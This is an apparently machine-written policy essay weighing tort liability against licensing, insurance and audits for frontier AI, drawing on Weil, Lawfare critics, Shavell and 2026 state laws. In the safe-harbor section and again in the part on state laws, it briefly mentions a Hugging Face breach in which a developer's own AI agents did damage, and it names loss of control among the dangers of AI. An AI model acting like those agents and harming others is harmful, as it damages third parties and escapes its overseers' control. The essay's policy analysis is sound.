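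Weil accepts that races for a winner-take-all prize can distort companies' decisions in ways that charging for harm does not fully correct. He also describes a less direct problem, in which a developer publishes details of a powerful model and helps its competitors catch up. This could lead the whole industry to take less care, but no court would make the developer pay for disasters its competitors later caused.

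Both developers in the example would gain from a binding agreement to wait. Ben Gil Friedman's proposal in Lawfare would give each another reason to want one, because rivals would have to pay the damages that a bankrupt developer could not. Each would still need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

Liability does help counter one common excuse for racing, which is that if a company does not build a dangerous system, a less careful competitor will. That argument may reassure the company's managers, but courts do not normally accept it as a defense, and the company would still have to pay for the harm its own system did.

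### Foreign developers, open models and governments

If one country charges developers for catastrophic risk, some may move to countries that do not. American victims could still sue them in the United States, but Weil notes that winning might not help much if the developer has few assets there. For example, a Texas electricity company might win $2 billion from a foreign developer that has only a rented office and a few laptops in the United States. To collect the rest, the company would have to persuade a court in the developer's own country to enforce the judgment.

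Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. A country with many AI developers and few victims would have little reason to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky's support for Hanson's scheme also depended on worldwide enforcement. Tran (2026) writes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI scholars have worked much more on preventing harm than on compensating for it, especially when the harm crosses borders.

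A country could act alone by requiring any developer that sells to its residents to keep insurance or assets within its borders. Large foreign companies would have a reason to comply with such a rule in the United States, since they want American customers. The rule would not reach a developer that sold nothing in the country but whose AI agents broke into computers there.

Open models also make it harder for victims to prove which model was responsible for an attack. When customers use a model on its developer's computers, the developer can keep logs that victims may later use as evidence. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a criminal can run a private copy and leave no such record. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer may therefore face fewer successful lawsuits if it releases a model in the riskier way. Under negligence, a jury could at least decide that publishing the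 weights was careless. Strict liability offers no such check, because a developer that nobody can connect to the harm pays nothing, however dangerous its decision was.

Governments are even harder to deter. They are often immune from lawsuits, and Weil thinks that even if they gave up this immunity, officials would respond more to politics than to damages paid by taxpayers. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would have much less influence on how those companies built their systems.

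### Harm that nobody can trace

Victims might also know that an AI system hurt them but be unable to prove that a safety test the developer skipped would have prevented the accident.

Courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation before. In a case Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain decided not to search for a missing sailor because more than five hours had passed between the last sighting and the captain learning he was gone. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. Another court ruled that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could conclude that the carelessness caused it. A developer that skipped a test for hacking ability and then released a model that hacked a hospital could lose under the same rule.

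Victims who do not know which company's model was involved are harder to help. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug for pregnant women that injured some of their daughters. The daughters often could not find out which manufacturer had made the drug, so California's highest court let them claim damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Under the same rule, if criminals used an unidentified open model to do $1 billion in damage, a developer with 30 percent of the market would owe $300 million.

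The comparison is imperfect because every company's DES was essentially the same drug, whereas one AI model may have much better safeguards than another. So a careful developer would have to pay for attacks that its model would have refused to help with. Courts could adjust each developer's share for how dangerous its model was, but they would need the kind of risk estimate that made Weil's formula hard to apply.

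### What if the developers would die too?

If a company's system killed everyone, its own managers, employees and shareholders would die too. That gives them a reason to be careful even without any law.

Weil replies that extinction is orders of magnitude less bad for a company's employees than for the world. In his earlier example of a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, the expected cost of everyone's death was $80 billion. If 10,000 people work at the company, the expected cost of their own deaths is $100,000. Employees who cared only about themselves would hardly notice a risk of this size.

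Fear of their own death should deter developers much more when the risk is higher, since few people would knowingly accept a 10 percent chance of dying for a bonus. Filan pointed out that many people who worry about AI put the overall chance of disaster above 10 percent. This suggests that developers who carry on may be misjudging the danger rather than ignoring harm to others. Higher damages would not correct that mistake unless an insurer or a jury judged the risk more accurately than the developers did.

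Some developers may see the danger but continue because they expect a rival to build the same system anyway. If they think they will die whether or not they stop, fear of death gives them no reason to stop. Liability could still give them a reason, because by stopping they would avoid paying damages for any smaller accident their own system caused before the catastrophe.

Liability therefore adds the most deterrence when the risk is too small to frighten the people taking it. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the correct charge for that risk is $80 billion, which the richest companies might be able to pay if a smaller accident were nearly certain to come first. If the chance is 1 percent, the charge is $800 trillion, more than any company could pay.

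## Can liability replace licensing, or do the two need each other?

Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing frontier AI, though not the only one. His critics would rely mainly on regulation but keep liability too. Both sides set out their reasons on the legal website Lawfare in 2024.

### Gap-filler or centerpiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gap until the United States has a proper regulator for frontier AI, and then support that regulator. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. They worry that harm is hard to trace, that very large damages are hard to collect, and that liability leaves too much to each company's own judgment of the risk.

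Suppose five companies could each earn $300 million by releasing similar models, and each model has a 2 percent chance of doing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million per model, so none of them should go ahead. But the companies estimate the chance at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent. The two most optimistic expect to pay only $100 million and $200 million in damages, so they would release their models even if they could pay for all the harm. A rule requiring the same precautions from everyone would also bind these two companies.

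Van der Merwe and colleagues also see advantages in liability. Courts can judge each case on its facts when technology has moved ahead of the rules. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts in many states than a single agency. Liability gives developers a reason to do more than the rules require.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the basic problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for those risks. Weil thinks regulation is good at making companies adopt well-known precautions but bad at making them look for new ones. He also argues that if a safety rule is clearly worth its cost, developers who expect to pay for harm will probably follow it anyway.

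He rejects the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act as a model. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but he thinks no set of rules could do the same for frontier AI, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of ability. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst disasters, with no cap.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful AI, because developers would pay for all the harm they caused but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would address this with grants, prizes and tax credits for useful work, which he considers better targeted than reducing developers' liability.

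Weil makes substantial exceptions. He thinks the government may have to regulate open models directly, because courts could not hold a developer liable for the racing that its published model sets off. He would also consider security rules, backed by government help, because a company may be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing its model, no matter how much it would owe afterward. And he accepts that tort law cannot deal with election interference.

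One of his opponents, Ramakrishnan, has changed position twice. A few months after the Lawfare article, he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that they were emerging, and that relying mainly on liability would become increasingly untenable.

Ramakrishnan has also suggested ways liability could enforce some of what a regulator would demand. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented a catastrophe. Developers would then have good reason to hire auditors and copy one another's best safeguards, even though no official would have to approve anything in advance. He doubts this would fully offset the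 incentive not to look for risks.

### Is compulsory insurance a license?

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model if it could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the damages itself. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

A developer that every insurer turned down would be in the same position as one refused a license. Car insurance is also compulsory, but it seldom works like a license, because many insurers compete for drivers and American states have arrangements to cover drivers whom insurers reject. A similar guarantee for AI developers would defeat Weil's purpose, since he wants insurers to turn away systems that look too dangerous.

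Legislators would hold much of the power because they would set the required amount. Frontier developers could easily meet a requirement of $50 million, the limit of the largest specialist AI policies, but a requirement of $10 billion would stop any developer that could not cover the sum itself. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities were dangerous and test for them before release, which is a large part of what a licensing agency would do.

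The richest companies could in effect license themselves. If the law required developers to show they could pay $10 billion in damages, a company with $100 billion to spare could set the money aside, while a startup with $1 billion would have to convince an insurer to cover it. The large company would have its own money at stake, but no outsider would have checked its work.

An insurer and an agency would also decide differently.

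| | Insurer | Licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can refuse cover until the developer shows it enough | Can demand records if the law allows |
| Harm it has reason to consider | Claims up to the policy's limit | Harm to anyone |
| Cost of refusing a safe model | A lost premium | Criticism, mostly from the developer |
| Cost of accepting a dangerous one | Claims up to the policy's limit | Public blame |
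| What a rejected developer can do | Try another insurer | Appeal to a court |
| Who can replace its managers | Its owners | Elected officials |

The policy limit is the most serious weakness. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an insurer that sold $10 billion of cover would expect to pay only $100 million, so it would gladly accept a $300 million premium. A licensing agency could refuse permission because of the $990 billion in damage that the policy wouldn't cover.

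Agencies have the opposite bias, toward rejecting models. Officials get the blame if a model they approved causes a disaster, but few people notice what they lose when officials reject a useful one. This is Robin Hanson's main complaint about committees with the power to hold back a technology. An insurer, by contrast, loses income whenever it refuses to cover a model.

Being able to try another insurer protects developers from a single unreasonable refusal, but it also lets reckless developers look for a lenient insurer. Cristian Trout's proposed mutual would prevent this if it were the only insurer, but a new company might then need its competitors' permission to enter the market. Lawmakers could give applicants a right to written reasons and an appeal, which would make the mutual even more like a licensing agency.

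Compulsory insurance is a form of license if cover is scarce and the required amount is high. Unlike a licensing regulator, though, an insurer loses money if it approves the wrong model. That is an advantage for accidents an insurer can pay for, but not for the much larger disasters that lead people to propose licensing.

### Why use both?

Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* also explains why minimum standards and liability can work better together than alone. A standard that is the same for every firm can be too low for the riskier ones, and liability gives those firms a reason to exceed it. The standard also requires some care from firms that might never be sued for the harm they cause.

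Two hypothetical AI developers look the same to an agency, but an accident at the first would do $1 billion in harm and an accident at the second would do $6 billion. Without a safety program, each has a 4 percent chance of an accident. A basic program costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 2 percent, and an extensive one costs $30 million and cuts it to 1 percent. A developer that causes an accident has a 40 percent chance of having to pay for the harm. The table shows which program each developer would choose and the total of its safety spending and expected harm.

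| Rule | Lower-risk developer | Higher-risk developer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive program required, no liability | Extensive: $40 million | Extensive: $90 million | $130 million |
| Liability only | None: $40 million | Extensive: $90 million | $130 million |
| Basic program required, plus liability | Basic: $30 million | Extensive: $90 million | $120 million |
| Basic program required, and it ends liability | Basic: $30 million | Basic: $130 million | $160 million |

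Under liability alone, the lower-risk developer skips the basic program because it costs $10 million and would save only $8 million in expected damages. Requiring the basic program corrects this. The higher-risk developer then voluntarily adopts the extensive program, because it costs an extra $20 million and saves the developer $24 million in damages.

With liability in place, the agency can require less than it would if regulation were the only tool. In the example, it requires the basic program instead of the extensive one, so the lower-risk developer does not pay for precautions it does not need. The same result holds generally in Shavell's model.

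But the argument for a low standard depends on liability working reasonably well. If the higher-risk developer had only $1 billion to lose, it would stop at the basic program, and the total cost would rise to $160 million. The agency would then do better to require the extensive program from both. For a catastrophe that no developer or insurer could pay for, the required standard has to provide nearly all the protection.

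Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason for using both. Under a negligence rule, firms may not know how much care a court will demand. Some take too little care because they hope the court will be lenient, and others take too much to be safe. A minimum standard makes the first group take more care. Like Shavell, they conclude that the standard should be lower when liability also applies. AI developers face much of this uncertainty, since courts have hardly begun to say what reasonable care means for them.

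Standards can also make lawsuits easier to decide. Courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, and they give weight to industry standards too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason. If an industry standard required developers to stop a test after a security alarm, Hugging Face could cite it in a lawsuit over OpenAI's decision to continue.

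Liability strengthens regulation in return, especially where fines are small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a frontier developer at most $1 million for a first violation. That is very little for a company above the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but the violation could also help a victim win a much larger judgment.

### Safe harbors

The last row of the table shows the risk of a safe harbor from liability. If completing the basic program ends a developer's liability, the higher-risk developer has no reason to do more, and the result is worse than using either regulation or liability alone. The safe harbor would be harmless if it required the extensive program, but to set that requirement the agency would have to know which program the riskiest developer needed.

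The protection can be weak or strong:

- Compliance can count as evidence of reasonable care, which is usually the rule now.
- The court can presume that a developer that complied took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise.
- Compliance can block the lawsuit altogether.

Approval before sale can exist with or without liability afterward, and American medical law has examples of both. The Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that a patient could sue a drug company over an inadequate warning even though federal regulators had approved the label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe.

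Dean Ball, the critic of tort law, has proposed a safe harbor for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the developer for failing to prevent it. The protection would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach, where the developer's own agents did the damage.

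California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, was based on a similar idea. Private organizations approved by the state would certify AI developers, and certification would help those developers defend against claims for personal injury and property damage.

With a safe harbor, developers would know what courts expected of them and would have a reason to let outsiders inspect their work. A certifier could update its standards faster than a legislature could. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, they may look for the most lenient one, as companies do with insurers. A government that can withdraw a certifier's authorization could limit this, though it would need enough expertise to recognize a bad audit.

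Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional shield from liability could freeze safety practices at whatever level the conditions require. This is a particular risk for AI because today's best practices may look careless in two years. A presumption of reasonable care that victims can rebut seems safer than immunity, because a developer that passed its audit but ignored a danger it discovered afterward could still lose in court.

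### The rules of 2026

The state laws of 2026 require developers to disclose information, but not to get permission before releasing a model. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage severe risks. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

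These laws support liability more than they replace it. Incident reports could help victims like Hugging Face find out who harmed them. A published safety framework also lets victims compare what the company promised with what it did, though this may encourage companies to promise as little as possible.

Outside audits have supporters on both sides of the Lawfare debate. Anderljung and Weil both co-wrote a paper on third-party audits of AI companies' safety and security, as did Ball and Trout (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*). A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the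 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

Testing before release comes closer to licensing, but its effect depends on whether the government can act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI were understaffed, models could therefore be released before it had finished evaluating them, whereas under a licensing law they would have to wait. The institute also suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent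 than a new industry of private ones.

Anthropic's proposals became stricter during the year. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them publicly. In June, Dario Amodei also called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

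In November, Amodei also proposed evaluators who work inside the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases.

| Rule | Does a developer need approval before release? |
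|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No |
| Proposed CAISI evaluation | No, but it has to allow time for a test |
| Amodei's November plan | Not necessarily, but the government could block a release |
| Compulsory insurance | In effect yes, from an insurer, unless it can cover the damages itself |
| Licensing | Yes, from an agency |

Amodei's waiting period would help with races between developers, which liability handles badly. If the law makes two rivals wait, neither falls behind the other by waiting. But the rule would not bind a foreign competitor, and a wait of 60 to 90 days may be too short to find a well-hidden flaw.

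In September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law and for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He is right that approval could protect developers from lawsuits, as it did for makers of medical devices. But Congress could require approval and state in the same law that it does not block such lawsuits.

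Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, has a similar suspicion. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the companies' requests for antitrust immunity, a regulator of their own and a block on state laws would all put AI beyond ordinary law. Her objection is strongest for the block on state laws, since most tort law is state law. If a federal statute also blocked ordinary tort claims, regulation would replace liability whether or not the new rules were good.

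Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb its fixed costs and smaller companies cannot. He pointed out that a large lab often has a single family of models, while other businesses build many small custom ones. If testing cost $20 million per model, a company that built 200 custom models for its clients would owe $4 billion.

A law limited to the most capable models would avoid most of this cost. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Courts can hold the companies behind those models liable without making all of them pay for tests, but many would be too small to pay for the damage from a serious accident.
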